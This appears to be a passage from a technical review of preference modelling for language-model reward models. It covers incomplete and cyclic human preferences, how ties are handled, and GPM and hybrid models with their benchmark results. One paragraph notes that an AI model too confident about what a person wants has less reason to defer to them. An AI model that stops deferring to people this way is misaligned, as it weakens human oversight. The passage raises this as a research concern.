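| picks B | picks A+ | the order A+, B, A |
| picks A | picks B | a cycle: A over B, B over A+, A+ over A |

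A quarter of Dana's triples form a cycle, the same rate as for someone who tosses a coin on all three pairs. But her cycles always run in the same direction, because the reverse cycle would require her to pick A over A+. Even if she made that mistake one time in ten, nine out of ten cycles would still run in the original direction. The direction test from the last section would therefore correctly reject the Bradley–Terry model for Dana, but a researcher would be wrong to conclude that her preferences are cyclic.

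Dana can also produce cycles without flipping a coin. If she picks whichever answer appears first when she cannot rank two, she produces a cycle every time the interface shows A before B and B before A+. If she instead picks the kinder answer in every hard case, she produces no cycles, and her choices look like those of someone with a complete ranking.

Choice frequencies alone cannot reveal the gap. Over many repetitions, Dana picks A over B half the time, B over A+ half the time, and always A+ over A. These frequencies add up to 2, the most the triangle inequality allows. Someone who alternates between the complete rankings A+, A, B and B, A+, A would produce the same frequencies. The two people differ only within a single sitting, where the second never produces a cycle.

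*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) argues that a person who must choose between incomparable options may pick at random and later reverse the choice, and so will look irrational to a learning system that assumes complete preferences. The paper considers an AI assistant that decides whether to act or to defer to a person. The assistant has less reason to defer if it is too sure of what the person wants and treats the person as irrational.

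### Testing for gaps with small improvements

Experimenters can distinguish an inability to rank two options from indifference by checking whether a small improvement to one option settles the choice. They keep one option fixed, improve the other in small steps, and let participants decline to choose at any step. Someone with complete preferences who values every improvement can be exactly indifferent at no more than one step.

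Cettolin and Riedl (2015), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences under Uncertainty*, ran such a test with two urns, each holding 100 red and black balls. Participants won €15 if a ball of their chosen colour was drawn. Urn B had an unknown mixture of colours. Urn A had a known mixture, which went from 100 winning balls to none over 21 rows, in steps of five. In each row, participants could pick A, pick B, or tick "I am indifferent between the two urns", which left the choice to a fair random device.

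Of the 35 students in the main analysis, 23 per cent never ticked the middle option, 29 per cent ticked it once, and 48 per cent ticked it at least twice. Most of those who ticked it repeatedly did so in consecutive rows. Cettolin and Riedl explain the pattern by supposing that people have a range of estimates for urn B. Someone whose estimates of the chance of winning from B range from 33 to 47 per cent cannot rank the urns when A offers a 35, 40 or 45 per cent chance.

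Two further experiments support this account. In one, a guaranteed €7.50 replaced urn B, and 90 per cent of participants chose the middle option at most once. If people had chosen that option earlier because they could not judge small differences clearly, they should have done so here too, although an unknown urn may blur judgment more than a sum of money does. In the other, urn B paid €20 instead of €15. This should have moved the range in which people declined to choose towards higher chances of winning from urn A, and it did.

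The samples were small, however. Cettolin and Riedl excluded 20 of the original 55 students for making plainly inferior choices in the first or last row, though they report similar results with everyone included. Participants may also have liked the random device for its own sake. The published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, states more cautiously that the choices conflict with complete preferences combined with an axiom called certainty independence. In this experiment, the axiom implies that anyone who prefers one urn also prefers it to a coin toss between the two. Someone who violates the axiom could have complete preferences and still want the coin toss.

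Danan and Ziegelmeyer (2006), in *Are preferences complete?*, instead let participants pay a small amount to postpone choosing between a gamble and a sure amount. Someone who is merely indifferent has no reason to pay, since either option would do. They concluded that preferences were "significantly incomplete". But a person may also pay for flexibility, perhaps because they expect to know later which option they prefer. As Cettolin and Riedl point out, the result shows incompleteness only if one assumes a link between incompleteness and a preference for flexibility.

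### Choosing at random on purpose

A liking for coin tosses is a serious rival explanation, because many people randomise deliberately. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, asked participants to choose between the same gambles three times. In one part of the experiment, other questions separated the repetitions, and participants were not told that questions would recur. In another, the repetitions came in a row, and participants were told they would.

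Ninety per cent of participants changed their answer to at least one question when the repetitions were far apart, and 71 per cent did when the repetitions came in a row. Nearly all the changes occurred on questions where neither gamble was clearly better. On some questions participants could also pay a small fee to have a computer toss a coin, and 29 per cent did so at least once, only on the hard questions. Of those who changed their answers when the repetitions came in a row, 79 per cent said afterwards that they had done so deliberately, typically to hedge or diversify.

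Shifting tastes can explain why someone answers a question differently half an hour later, but they do not easily explain why someone gives different answers when asked the same question three times in a row and knows it is the same. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their test assumes tastes do not change that quickly. If tastes can change from one moment to the next, the results are also consistent with random tastes.

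Deliberate randomisation is hard to tell apart from incomparability because both can arise from the same conflict. Suppose someone applies two standards. Option X scores 10 on the first and 0 on the second, and option Y scores 0 on the first and 10 on the second. If the person ranks options only when the standards agree, X and Y are incomparable. If the person judges every option by its worse expected score, X and Y are both worth 0, but a fair coin toss between them is worth 5. In this second case the person has complete preferences and prefers the coin toss to either option.

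The second person would also pass the small-improvement test for incomparability. If X improves to 11 and 1, its worse score is 1, but a coin toss between the improved X and Y has an expected score of 5.5 on both standards, so the person still chooses the coin toss.

In *Ranges of Randomization*, Agranov and Ortoleva kept one option fixed, varied the other from row to row, and let participants randomise between them in each row. Most participants randomised in most rows, over ranges that Agranov and Ortoleva call "very large". Exact indifference cannot explain this, but incomplete preferences and hedging both can. In *Motivating Mixtures*, Adeney designed an experiment to separate the reasons people mix options. Stochastic choice accounted for most of the mixing, and incomplete preferences for only a small part. Treating every choice to randomise as a sign of incomplete preferences would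 therefore probably overstate how common they are.

### Letting people say that they don't know

In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) did not use coin tosses. Their 639 main participants compared gambles whose payoffs depended on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. One gamble paid $2 for a verb and $14 otherwise. For each of 50 comparisons, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank both "exactly the same", or answer "I don't know how I rank Gambles 1 and 2". They also answered the same 50 comparisons with only the first two options available.

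It is difficult to design payments that encourage people to report uncertainty honestly. Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that an algorithm would use their answers to estimate their preferences, predict which of two other gambles they would prefer, and pay them according to that gamble. The algorithm excluded every "I don't know" answer. Participants therefore had a reason to choose when they knew what they preferred and to say "I don't know" when a guess would make the prediction less accurate.

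On this measure, 39 per cent of participants showed incompleteness by answering "I don't know" at least once, but this answer was given in only about 3 per cent of all comparisons. "Exactly the same" was slightly more common, at 4.5 per cent. When Nielsen and Rigotti made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share of participants who abstained at least once rose to 76 per cent. Answers from a language model differ in more ways than these gambles do, so annotators might abstain more often, but we cannot infer how often from the rate for gambles.

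More information would not have helped participants rank most of the options they left unranked. Among participants who were unsure how likely a verb was, 43 per cent abstained at least once, compared with 36 per cent of those who felt certain. Abstention was just as widespread when Nielsen and Rigotti stated the exact probability. Participants seem to have been unsure mainly about how much risk they wanted to take.

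The experiment also provides the most direct evidence on how forced choice affects transitivity. Participants violated transitivity far more often when they had to pick a winner. Incomparability and indifference could explain about a third of the violations, so gaps in people's rankings do lead to some inconsistent choices, but most violations must have other causes.

Nielsen and Rigotti found that 95 per cent of participants, at least once, ranked one gamble higher when they could abstain and the other higher when they could not. They interpret these reversals as incompleteness, meaning that people could not rank some pairs of gambles but did not report it. But each person had about 45 chances to reverse a clear preference, so if people made mistakes 6 or 7 per cent of the time, about 95 per cent would reverse at least once. Reversals were most frequent on the questions where other participants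 most often abstained. That pattern is consistent with unreported incompleteness, but also with random error, if people abstain and make mistakes most often when the gambles are close in value.

Other experiments also suggest that people can hesitate without being inconsistent. *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) compares people who had to choose with people who could defer. Most of those who deferred departed from the standard model of rational choice mainly by hesitating, and the choices they made were largely consistent. A model with transitive but incomplete preferences explained most of these people's behavior better than a model with a complete ranking. The people who had to choose were less consistent, though the difference seemed to shrink during the experiment, perhaps because they were working out what they preferred.

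*Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) reports an experiment without risk in which participants could select several items from a menu, which let them show indifference directly. Stable preferences that allowed for ties or incomparable pairs explained the choices of nearly 60 per cent of participants. Ties were a normal part of those preferences, so people who do not pick a winner may be indifferent rather than unable to compare the options.

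### Unstable moral judgments

Most of these experiments used money, where people agree that more is better. Moral choices can set one person's claim against another's. Boerstler and colleagues (2024), in *On the Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two patients should receive the only available kidney and repeated the questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial pairs, participants changed their answers about 10 to 18 per cent of the time. These changes were associated with longer response times and greater reported difficulty.

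Agranov and Ortoleva found something similar over a much shorter period. In a small additional experiment, participants chose three times in a row between the same two ways of dividing money among other participants, and 42 per cent varied their answers. They knew the question was repeated, so forgetting cannot explain the variation.

People who cannot rank two claims might well give unstable answers. But so might people with a weak preference that noise sometimes outweighs, or people who think it fairest to give each side a chance. To separate these explanations, researchers could improve one side's claim slightly, for example by giving one of two transplant patients an extra year of life expectancy. People who had a weak preference or considered the claims tied should then choose more consistently. If answers stayed just as unstable, even though the same people always favoured the extra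 year when it was the only difference between two patients, incomparability would be a better explanation than noise.

### What "tie", "both bad" and "unsure" record

Some interfaces for comparing language models let people avoid picking a winner. Chatbot Arena, for instance, has let voters choose "tie" or "both are bad". These labels combine several different judgments.

| Label | What the annotator may mean | What a follow-up question could reveal |
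|---|---|---|
| Tie | The answers are equally good, or the annotator cannot rank them, or the difference is not worth the effort | Whether a small correction to one answer would settle the choice |
| Both bad | Neither answer is acceptable | Which one is less bad, if either |
| Unsure | The annotator doesn't know the facts, or doesn't know how to weigh the values involved | Whether checking the facts would settle the choice |

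"Both bad" doesn't tell us which answer is better, since an annotator may find both unacceptable and still have a firm view about which is worse. "Unsure" covers both sources of incompleteness that Nielsen and Rigotti tried to separate. A search engine can help an annotator who doesn't know which answer gets the dosage right, but not one who doesn't know how blunt an answer to a frightened patient should be.

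Developers usually count a tie as half a vote for each option and discard pairs that the judge cannot compare, according to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026). This practice goes back at least to a 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences.

Discarding these pairs can make a divided verdict look clear. Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers. Thirty prefer the first, 10 prefer the second and 60 cannot rank them. If the developer drops the 60, the first answer has three quarters of the votes and the reward gap is 1.10, the same as if 75 annotators had preferred the first answer and 25 the second. If the developer splits the 60 evenly instead, the first answer has 60 per cent of the votes and the gap is 0.41, the same as if everyone had ranked the answers and split 60 to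 40. In both cases, the training data no longer show that most annotators could not rank the answers.

Counting an unranked pair as half a win for each option also distorts comparisons that people can make. Suppose annotators prefer A+ to A 90 per cent of the time but cannot rank B against either, and the developer splits both of those pairs this way. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted Bradley–Terry model puts B midway between A and A+. It then predicts that people prefer A+ to A only 76 per cent of the time. It also predicts that they prefer A+ to B 64 per cent of the time, although the annotators could not rank those two.

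Statisticians have extended the Bradley–Terry model to include ties. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge cannot see a difference below some threshold. In Davidson's 1970 model, the chance of a tie is

$$P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu}{e^{\delta/2}+e^{-\delta/2}+\nu},$$

where $\delta$ is the difference between the two scores and $\nu$ sets how common ties are. Drago and colleagues cite recent work in which such models let developers include tied pairs in direct preference optimisation without the loss of performance that ties otherwise cause.

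Both models treat a tie as a sign that the scores are close, which is true only if ties reflect indifference rather than incomparability. Suppose half of the annotators call A and B a tie and the rest divide evenly, so that $\delta=0$ and $\nu=2$. If people who pick a winner prefer A+, a slightly corrected copy of A, to A by nine to one, Davidson's model predicts that 56 per cent will prefer A+ to B, 6 per cent will prefer B, and 38 per cent will call it a tie. If the annotators who chose a tie had instead found A and B incomparable, the shares might stay at 25, 25 and 50 per cent. Developers could therefore test whether ties reflect indifference or incomparability by adding slightly corrected copies of some answers to the data.

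### Representing gaps with several utilities

To represent a gap rather than remove it, a model needs more than one number per answer. Nielsen and Rigotti trace the idea to the economist Robert Aumann, who in 1962 dropped completeness from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. In his approach, a person has a set $U$ of utility functions and ranks one option above another only when all of them agree:

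$$A\succsim B\quad\text{if and only if}\quad u(A)\ge u(B)\ \text{for every } u\in U.$$

The symbol $\succsim$ means "at least as good as". Dana's rule is an example with two utilities, one for accuracy and one for kindness. Truman Bewley proposed a similar model for uncertain facts, in which a person has one utility function but several probability estimates, and ranks two options only when every estimate leads to the same ranking. The range of estimates for Cettolin and Riedl's urn fits this model.

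A set of utility functions can represent any of the gaps in Dana's ranking, but it cannot represent a true preference cycle. Each function orders the options transitively, so the rankings on which they all agree are transitive too. If annotators really prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, adding more utility functions of this kind won't help.

A single reward picks one best answer, or several tied ones. A model with several utilities instead gives the developer a Pareto front, the set of answers that no other answer beats on every count. For Dana, this set contains A+ and B. The model correctly rules out A, but somebody still has to decide whether the chatbot should be kind or accurate.

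### Learning from "incomparable" as an answer

Drago and colleagues use the multi-utility idea to learn from comparisons. In their setting, a judge sees two sequences of actions and says that the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. Each sequence has a hidden score on each of $d$ objectives, such as speed and safety for a self-driving car. The judge's answer depends, with some randomness, on the differences between the two sequences' scores.

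They require any model of the judge to behave sensibly in extreme cases. If one option is far better on every objective, the most likely answer must be that it is better. If the options are equal on every objective, the most likely answer must be "equivalent". If each option is far better on some objective, the most likely answer must be "incomparable".

The main negative result is that, with two or more objectives, no model that meets these requirements has a loss that is convex in the score differences for all four answers. A line of pairs can run from one where the first option is much faster but much less safe, through one where the options are equal, to one where the first is much slower but much safer. The loss for the answer "incomparable" should be low at both ends of this line and high in the middle, but a convex function cannot have that shape. Keeping that loss constant along the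 line doesn't help, because the losses for the other answers are then restricted in the same way. Training may therefore settle on a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, which cannot happen with the Bradley–Terry loss when each answer has its own free score.

Drago and colleagues then propose a specific model. Writing $\delta_i$ for the difference on objective $i$, they give each answer a weight $e^{s}$, with

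$$s_{\text{first}}=\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i,\qquad s_{\text{second}}=-\tfrac12\sum_i\delta_i,\qquad s_{\text{equal}}=\alpha,\qquad s_{\text{incomp}}=\gamma\sqrt d\;\mathrm{sd}(\delta)+\beta.$$

The probability of an answer is its weight divided by the sum of all four. The standard deviation $\mathrm{sd}(\delta)$ is large when the objectives favor different options, which makes "incomparable" more likely. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how readily the judge gives the last two answers, and $\gamma$ sets how sensitive the judge is to conflict between objectives. With a single objective and no "incomparable" answer, the formula becomes Davidson's tie model, and removing ties as well gives the Bradley–Terry model.

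The table shows the predictions for two objectives when $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ and $\gamma=\tfrac12$.

| Differences on the two objectives | First better | Second better | Equivalent | Incomparable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +4 and +4 | 94% | <1% | 5% | 2% |
| 0 and 0 | 17% | 17% | 48% | 17% |
| +4 and −4 | 5% | 5% | 13% | 78% |
| +6 and −2 | 27% | <1% | 10% | 62% |

The last row is a small-improvement test, which takes the conflicting pair from the row above and improves the first option by 2 on both objectives. "Incomparable" remains the most common answer, as expected. But the judges who pick a winner favour the first option by 55 to one, although they divided evenly before the improvement.

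This happens because the odds between "first" and "second" depend only on the sum of the differences. If a judge who follows this model had to pick a winner, and "first" and "second" kept their relative proportions, the choices would fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the sum of the objectives as the reward. The model allows the answer "incomparable", but it does not describe Dana, whose forced choices stay evenly split after an improvement and so produce cycles.

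The same feature limits what a developer can learn. Drago and colleagues prove that, with sufficiently varied comparisons, the four answers determine the sum of the objectives. If there are two objectives, the answers also determine the separate objectives, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. If there are three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives can predict the same answers. The developer also has to know the number of objectives in advance, which seems easier when people are comparing cars than when they are comparing conversations.

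If training finds the best possible fit, the bound on the model's error shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. If training stops at a local optimum, the bound also includes a term proportional to how often the judge answers "incomparable", and further comparisons don't reduce that term. For two objectives, Drago and colleagues give a procedure that finds the best fit.

Their tests used a simulated judge instead of people. The judge compared 5,000 pairs of paths through a grid of 25 squares. The objectives were to reach a target in one corner, to reach the top row and, in a harder version, to avoid obstacles. With two objectives, the learned rewards located the target almost exactly and reproduced the preference for higher rows. The judge followed the same formula that the researchers were fitting, so the test shows that the method can recover hidden objectives when its assumptions hold.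 Finding out whether human annotators use "incomparable" in a similar way would require data that keep the label.

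## What can a general preference model represent that a scalar reward cannot?

A set of several utilities cannot represent a preference cycle, but a general preference model can, because it scores pairs of answers instead of single answers. For two answers to the same prompt, it outputs the log-odds that people prefer the first to the second:

$$s(y_1,y_2)=\ln\frac{P(y_1\succ y_2)}{P(y_2\succ y_1)},\qquad P(y_1\succ y_2)=\sigma\big(s(y_1,y_2)\big).$$

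In the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ must equal $r(y_1)-r(y_2)$, so the log-odds around a loop of answers add up to zero. A general preference model does not have this constraint. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each two times in three, the model can assign log-odds of 0.69 to all three comparisons and predict every frequency correctly.

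### Reading two answers at once

The most direct way to score a pair of answers is to train a language model as a classifier. It takes the prompt and both answers as one text and outputs the probability that people prefer the first answer. This works for any pattern of preferences, but it takes a lot of computation. $K$ answers form $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so comparing every pair among 100 answers requires 4,950 runs of the classifier. A scalar reward model needs only 100 runs, one for each answer.

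The order of the answers can also change which one the model prefers. A language model processes text from left to right, so it processes the second answer with the first in context, but not the reverse. It might give A a 60 per cent chance of winning when A comes first, and B a 55 per cent chance when B comes first, which cannot both be right. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, report that shuffling the order during training reduces this problem but leaves the output highly asymmetric. Averaging the results from both orders would remove the contradiction but double the number of runs to 9,900.

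### Turning answers into arrows

Zhang and colleagues' own General Preference Model (GPM) avoids both problems. Its language model reads each answer separately, like a scalar reward model, but it outputs a vector, or list of numbers, instead of a single number. A fixed formula then compares the vectors. If each answer has two numbers, $v=(a,b)$, the score is

$$s(y_1,y_2)=a_1b_2-b_1a_2.$$

Swapping the answers reverses the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry, so the probabilities for the two orders always add up to 1. In matrix notation, the score is $\langle Rv_1,v_2\rangle$, where the skew-symmetric operator $R=\begin{bmatrix}0&-1\\1&0\end{bmatrix}$ rotates a vector by 90 degrees. GPM splits longer vectors into pairs of numbers, applies the formula to each pair, multiplies each result by a weight that depends on the prompt, and adds up the results. Comparing 100 answers still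 involves 4,950 pairs of answers, but the language model runs only 100 times, and the rest is simple arithmetic.

*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the formula to earlier work that generalised von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory to allow cyclic preferences.

The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which each answer's vector is $(r,1)$, where $r$ is its reward. The formula then gives $r_1\times1-1\times r_2$, the difference between the rewards.

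We can represent a cycle by drawing each answer's vector as an arrow from the centre of a circle. If all the arrows have length 1, the score is the sine of the anticlockwise angle from the first arrow to the second. An answer therefore beats any other answer whose arrow is less than half a turn anticlockwise from its own.

Suppose A points to 0 degrees, B to 120 and C to 240. The angle from A to B is 120 degrees, and $\sin 120°=0.87$, so people prefer A to B with probability $\sigma(0.87)=0.70$. The angles from B to C and from C back to A are also 120 degrees, so people prefer B to C and C to A with the same probability. Multiplying the scores by 0.8 would lower each probability to two thirds.

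The three probabilities of about 0.70 add up to 2.11, more than the maximum of 2 for a mixture of transitive rankings. GPM can therefore represent choices that no group of people with transitive rankings could make. But if all the arrows lie within half a circle, they form an ordinary ranking. For example, with arrows at 0, 40 and 80 degrees, A beats both B and C, and B beats C.

In practice, Zhang and colleagues fix the length of every vector at 1 to keep training stable. Because of this constraint, GPM with two numbers per answer can only approximate the Bradley–Terry model, using small angles and a large weight. With four numbers, it can match the Bradley–Terry model exactly by storing the leftover length in a second pair with a weight of zero.

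### How much can the vectors represent?

Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors of this kind can represent any pattern of preferences. Vectors with $2k$ numbers each can exactly reproduce any table of scores between $k$ answers, as long as swapping two answers reverses the sign of their score.

The proof works by storing the table in the vectors. The first half of each answer's vector identifies the answer, and the second half lists its scores against every answer, each divided by two. In the cycle with scores of 0.69, A's vector would contain (1, 0, 0) to identify it and (0, 0.35, −0.35) for its halved scores against A, B and C. To compare A with B, the formula takes 0.35 from A's vector, subtracts the −0.35 in B's, and gets 0.69 (not 0.70, because the halved scores shown here are rounded up).

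This guarantee requires longer vectors as the number of answers grows. The models Zhang and colleagues trained represent each answer with two to eight numbers, but a prompt has almost unlimited possible answers. Vectors this short still restrict which preferences GPM can represent, although less than a scalar does.

Two numbers per answer are too few to represent a cycle among A, B and C if a fourth answer, D, beats all three. The arrows for A, B and C cannot all lie within half a circle, because they would then form a ranking instead of a cycle. But D can only beat answers whose arrows lie within the half circle ahead of D's arrow, so it cannot beat all three. A scalar reward model would correctly rank D first but get the cycle wrong, which probably makes it better than the two-number model for a developer who wants the best answer.

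Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, solve this problem by combining the two approaches. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model gives each answer both a reward and a vector:

$$s(y_1,y_2)=\underbrace{r_1-r_2}_{\text{transitive}}+\underbrace{v_1^{\top}Wv_2}_{\text{cyclic}},$$

where $W$ is a skew-symmetric matrix like $R$. Suppose A, B and C have a reward of 0 and arrows 120 degrees apart, and D has a reward of 2. If the vector part of the score always lies between −1 and 1, D's score against each of the others is at least 1. It therefore beats each of them with a probability of at least 0.73, and the other three still form a cycle.

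Huang and colleagues prove that GPM needs at least four numbers per answer to represent D and the cycle together. They also claim that, however many numbers each answer gets, there is some cycle for which GPM can't represent an answer that beats every member. Their proof doesn't establish this, because it assumes a particular set of vectors for the cycle, in which every pair of numbers contains a copy of the same circle. One pair could represent the same preferences, leaving another for D. Their own example showing that four numbers can be enough already works for a cycle of any length.

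Their claim does hold if the model must also reproduce the exact margins between the answers in the cycle. Suppose five answers are arranged in a circle, and each beats the next two and loses to the other two, always by the same margin. Reproducing these margins takes at least four numbers per answer. With only four, the five answers' vectors must add up to zero. The scores of any sixth answer against the five then also add up to zero, so it cannot beat them all. With six numbers per answer, it can.

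GPM's difficulty with D therefore depends on the length of its vectors. Huang and colleagues point out that their hybrid is itself a GPM that reserves part of each vector for a reward. It needs only three numbers per answer to represent both D and the cycle.

### Splitting preferences into a ranking and a remainder

The hybrid is based on a theorem from game theory that any set of pairwise scores can be split into a transitive part and a cyclic part. We calculate each answer's average score against all the answers, including a score of 0 against itself. The transitive part of a comparison is the difference between the two answers' averages. The cyclic part is the remainder, which averages to zero for every answer.

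In the earlier example, people choose A over B 73 per cent of the time, B over C 73 per cent of the time, and A over C 75 per cent of the time. The average scores of A, B and C are therefore 0.7, 0 and −0.7.

| Comparison | Score | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| B over C | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| A over C | 1.1 | 1.4 | −0.3 |

These preferences have a cyclic part but no preference cycle, since the majorities follow the order A, B, C. The cyclic part includes every departure from the Bradley–Terry formula, even those that a different link function would fix, so its presence is not evidence of a preference cycle.

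The split also depends on which answers we include in the average. In a symmetric cycle with scores of 0.69, all three averages are zero, so the preferences are entirely cyclic. If we add a duplicate of C, B's average rises to 0.17 and A's falls to −0.17. The transitive part now ranks B first, C second and A last, although nobody's preferences have changed. The Borda count has a similar weakness.

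In a trained hybrid, the two parts don't separate cleanly. The vector part is purely cyclic only if the vectors average to zero across answers. In one of Huang and colleagues' models, which had two numbers in each vector, the average was (0.13, −0.51). If we write $m$ for this average, the vector part equals

$$v_1^{\top}Wv_2=\big(v_1^{\top}Wm-v_2^{\top}Wm\big)+(v_1-m)^{\top}W(v_2-m).$$

The first bracket is a difference between two numbers, one for each answer, so it works exactly like a reward. Only the last term is purely cyclic. The average vector has length 0.53, compared with 1 for each individual vector, so the reward hidden in the first bracket could be substantial. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the vector part may have absorbed some transitive signal. We therefore can't use the size of the hybrid's "cyclic" part to measure how cyclic people's preferences are.

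### Tests on constructed cycles

Zhang and colleagues tested whether GPM can learn cycles by constructing some from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI system rated answers for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three answers in which different criteria favoured different answers. For example, A might be rated above B for honesty, B above C for helpfulness, and C above A for honesty. They then labelled A as preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

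These cyclic preferences come from switching the criterion between comparisons without including it in the prompt, and nobody expressed them. If the prompt included the criterion, a scalar reward model could fit every label, because the ratings for each criterion form an ordinary ranking.

The four datasets had 216 to 363 examples each. GPM predicted 100 per cent of the preferences in all four. The Bradley–Terry model predicted between 61.6 and 62.9 per cent in three of them and 50.0 per cent in the fourth. Only the fourth result fits the claim in Zhang and colleagues' abstract that any Bradley–Terry model "behaves like a random guess" on cyclic preferences. A scalar reward can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so its maximum accuracy is 66.7 per cent, and the other three results were close to that.

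Zhang and colleagues trained the models for 50 passes through the data and tested them on comparisons from the same datasets, although they say the test pairs differed from the training pairs. The experiment shows that GPM can learn a cycle when the data contain one, but it provides no evidence about how often people's preferences are cyclic.

Zhang and colleagues also give two examples from UltraFeedback to argue that cycles can occur without a change of criterion. One uses a prompt for a history of the Mississippi Arts Center. They suggest that "some evaluators" would prefer response B to C because it is about the right institution, while others would prefer C to A because it is more thorough. They report no votes, and the cycle would combine different evaluators' preferences. The ratings they list don't form a cycle. Averaged over the four criteria, they are 4.25 for C, 3.5 for A and 3.25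 for B.

Huang and colleagues used the same method to construct cycles, then added a fourth answer that beat the other three on every selected criterion. The models first learned to recognise the best answer, which raised their accuracy from about 50 to 75 per cent, and then began to learn the cycle. The hybrid learned to recognise the best answer faster than a GPM with four numbers per answer and finished with higher accuracy. A GPM with two numbers per answer failed to learn the cycle, which supports the geometric argument about D, but again only for constructed cycles.

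### Do better benchmark scores come from modelling cycles?

Both models also did better than Bradley–Terry models on ordinary tests of reward models. The main test in Zhang and colleagues' paper comes from *RewardBench* (2024), which consists of prompts with one chosen and one rejected answer. Two answers cannot form a cycle, so a scalar reward model could get a perfect score by giving every chosen answer a reward of 1 and every rejected answer 0.

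GPM's higher scores on this benchmark therefore cannot come from representing cycles among the test answers. The ability to represent cycles could still help indirectly if the training data contain conflicting patterns that distort a scalar reward but not GPM's vectors. Neither paper tests this explanation, and the higher scores could have more ordinary causes, such as GPM's use of several numbers per answer instead of one, or differences in training.

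The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. Both papers trained models on Skywork, a collection of about 80,000 preference pairs. The table shows average RewardBench scores, using the best GPM from each paper.

| Base model and paper | Bradley–Terry | GPM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B, Zhang and colleagues | 74.85 | 82.29 | 7.44 |
| Gemma-2B, Huang and colleagues | 79.76 | 80.99 | 1.23 |
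| Llama-3.1-8B, Zhang and colleagues | 90.56 | 91.90 | 1.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Huang and colleagues | 90.46 | 91.14 | 0.68 |

When Huang and colleagues retrained the models, GPM's advantage over the Bradley–Terry model with the smaller base model fell from 7.44 points to 1.23, mainly because their Bradley–Terry model was much better than Zhang and colleagues'. Their GPMs represented each answer as a vector of only two or four numbers, while Zhang and colleagues' best GPM used six. But vector length doesn't explain most of the change, because Zhang and colleagues' four-number GPM still led their Bradley–Terry model by 5.58 points.

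Huang and colleagues' main test was a harder benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (2025). In five of its six categories, the model must pick the one correct answer out of four. The sixth category, Ties, contains prompts with several correct answers. To do well, a model must score every correct answer above every incorrect one, and the gap between the two groups must be larger than the differences among the correct answers. A scalar reward model could again get a perfect score by giving every correct answer 1 and every incorrect answer 0.

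With Llama-3.1-8B, the best GPM did no better on average than the Bradley–Terry model (70.08 against 70.10), while the best hybrid scored 70.95, a gain of 0.85 points over Bradley–Terry. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026) gives the number of prompts in most of the categories, so we can convert some of these percentages into numbers of prompts.

| Category | Prompts | Bradley–Terry | Hybrid | Difference in prompts |
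|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 64.63% | 68.42% | +18 |
| Focus (relevance to the question) | 495 | 90.91% | 94.75% | +19 |
| Maths | 183 | 64.48% | 60.11% | −8 |

The hybrid may well be better at judging facts and relevance, but these categories are not obviously related to cycles. Huang and colleagues emphasize the Ties category, where the hybrid scored 74.51 and the Bradley–Terry model 73.53. All the Ties scores they report are multiples of 1/102, so the two models seem to differ by a single prompt.

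Small changes to the design had effects of a similar size. When Huang and colleagues let the vectors in a larger version of the hybrid have any length, its average rose from 70.67 to 71.25, the highest score they report with this base model. Their theory uses the fixed length to help keep the vector part purely cyclic, so this version should have separated the two parts less well. They report only one score for each design, so we cannot tell how much the scores would vary if they retrained the same model.

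### Higher win rates from longer answers

Developers use preference models to train better language models. Zhang and colleagues used GPM and the Bradley–Terry model to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in three rounds, with two training methods that compare a model's answers with one another. They evaluated the trained models on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses a language model as a judge to measure how often a model's answers beat those of GPT-4-turbo. Such judges tend to favour long answers, so the benchmark also reports a length-controlled win rate.

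The table shows the results after the third round. SPPO and GPO are training methods, and 2B and 8B are the sizes of the preference models in billions of parameters. Each cell lists the Bradley–Terry result first and the GPM result second.

| Preference model and method | Raw win rate (%) | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, SPPO | 42.12 / 45.61 | 40.01 / 36.06 | 2,136 / 2,498 |
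| 2B, GPO | 44.20 / 48.25 | 42.21 / 37.74 | 2,151 / 2,582 |
| 8B, SPPO | 40.92 / 41.64 | 42.55 / 39.45 | 1,948 / 2,385 |
| 8B, GPO | 38.56 / 41.54 | 40.37 / 38.98 | 1,969 / 3,249 |

In every row, GPM has the higher raw win rate and the lower length-controlled win rate. Over all three rounds, GPM led on raw win rate in all 12 comparisons but on length-controlled win rate in only two. Most of its apparent advantage therefore seems to come from longer answers.

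Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may be better at recognising the value of comprehensive answers. That is possible, but the model whose answers grew to an average length of 3,249 also fell from 8.03 to 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench after training, as scored by GPT-4. When Zhang and colleagues changed the training to correct for length, the length-controlled win rates were almost identical, at 45.55 per cent for GPM and 45.51 per cent for the Bradley–Terry model.

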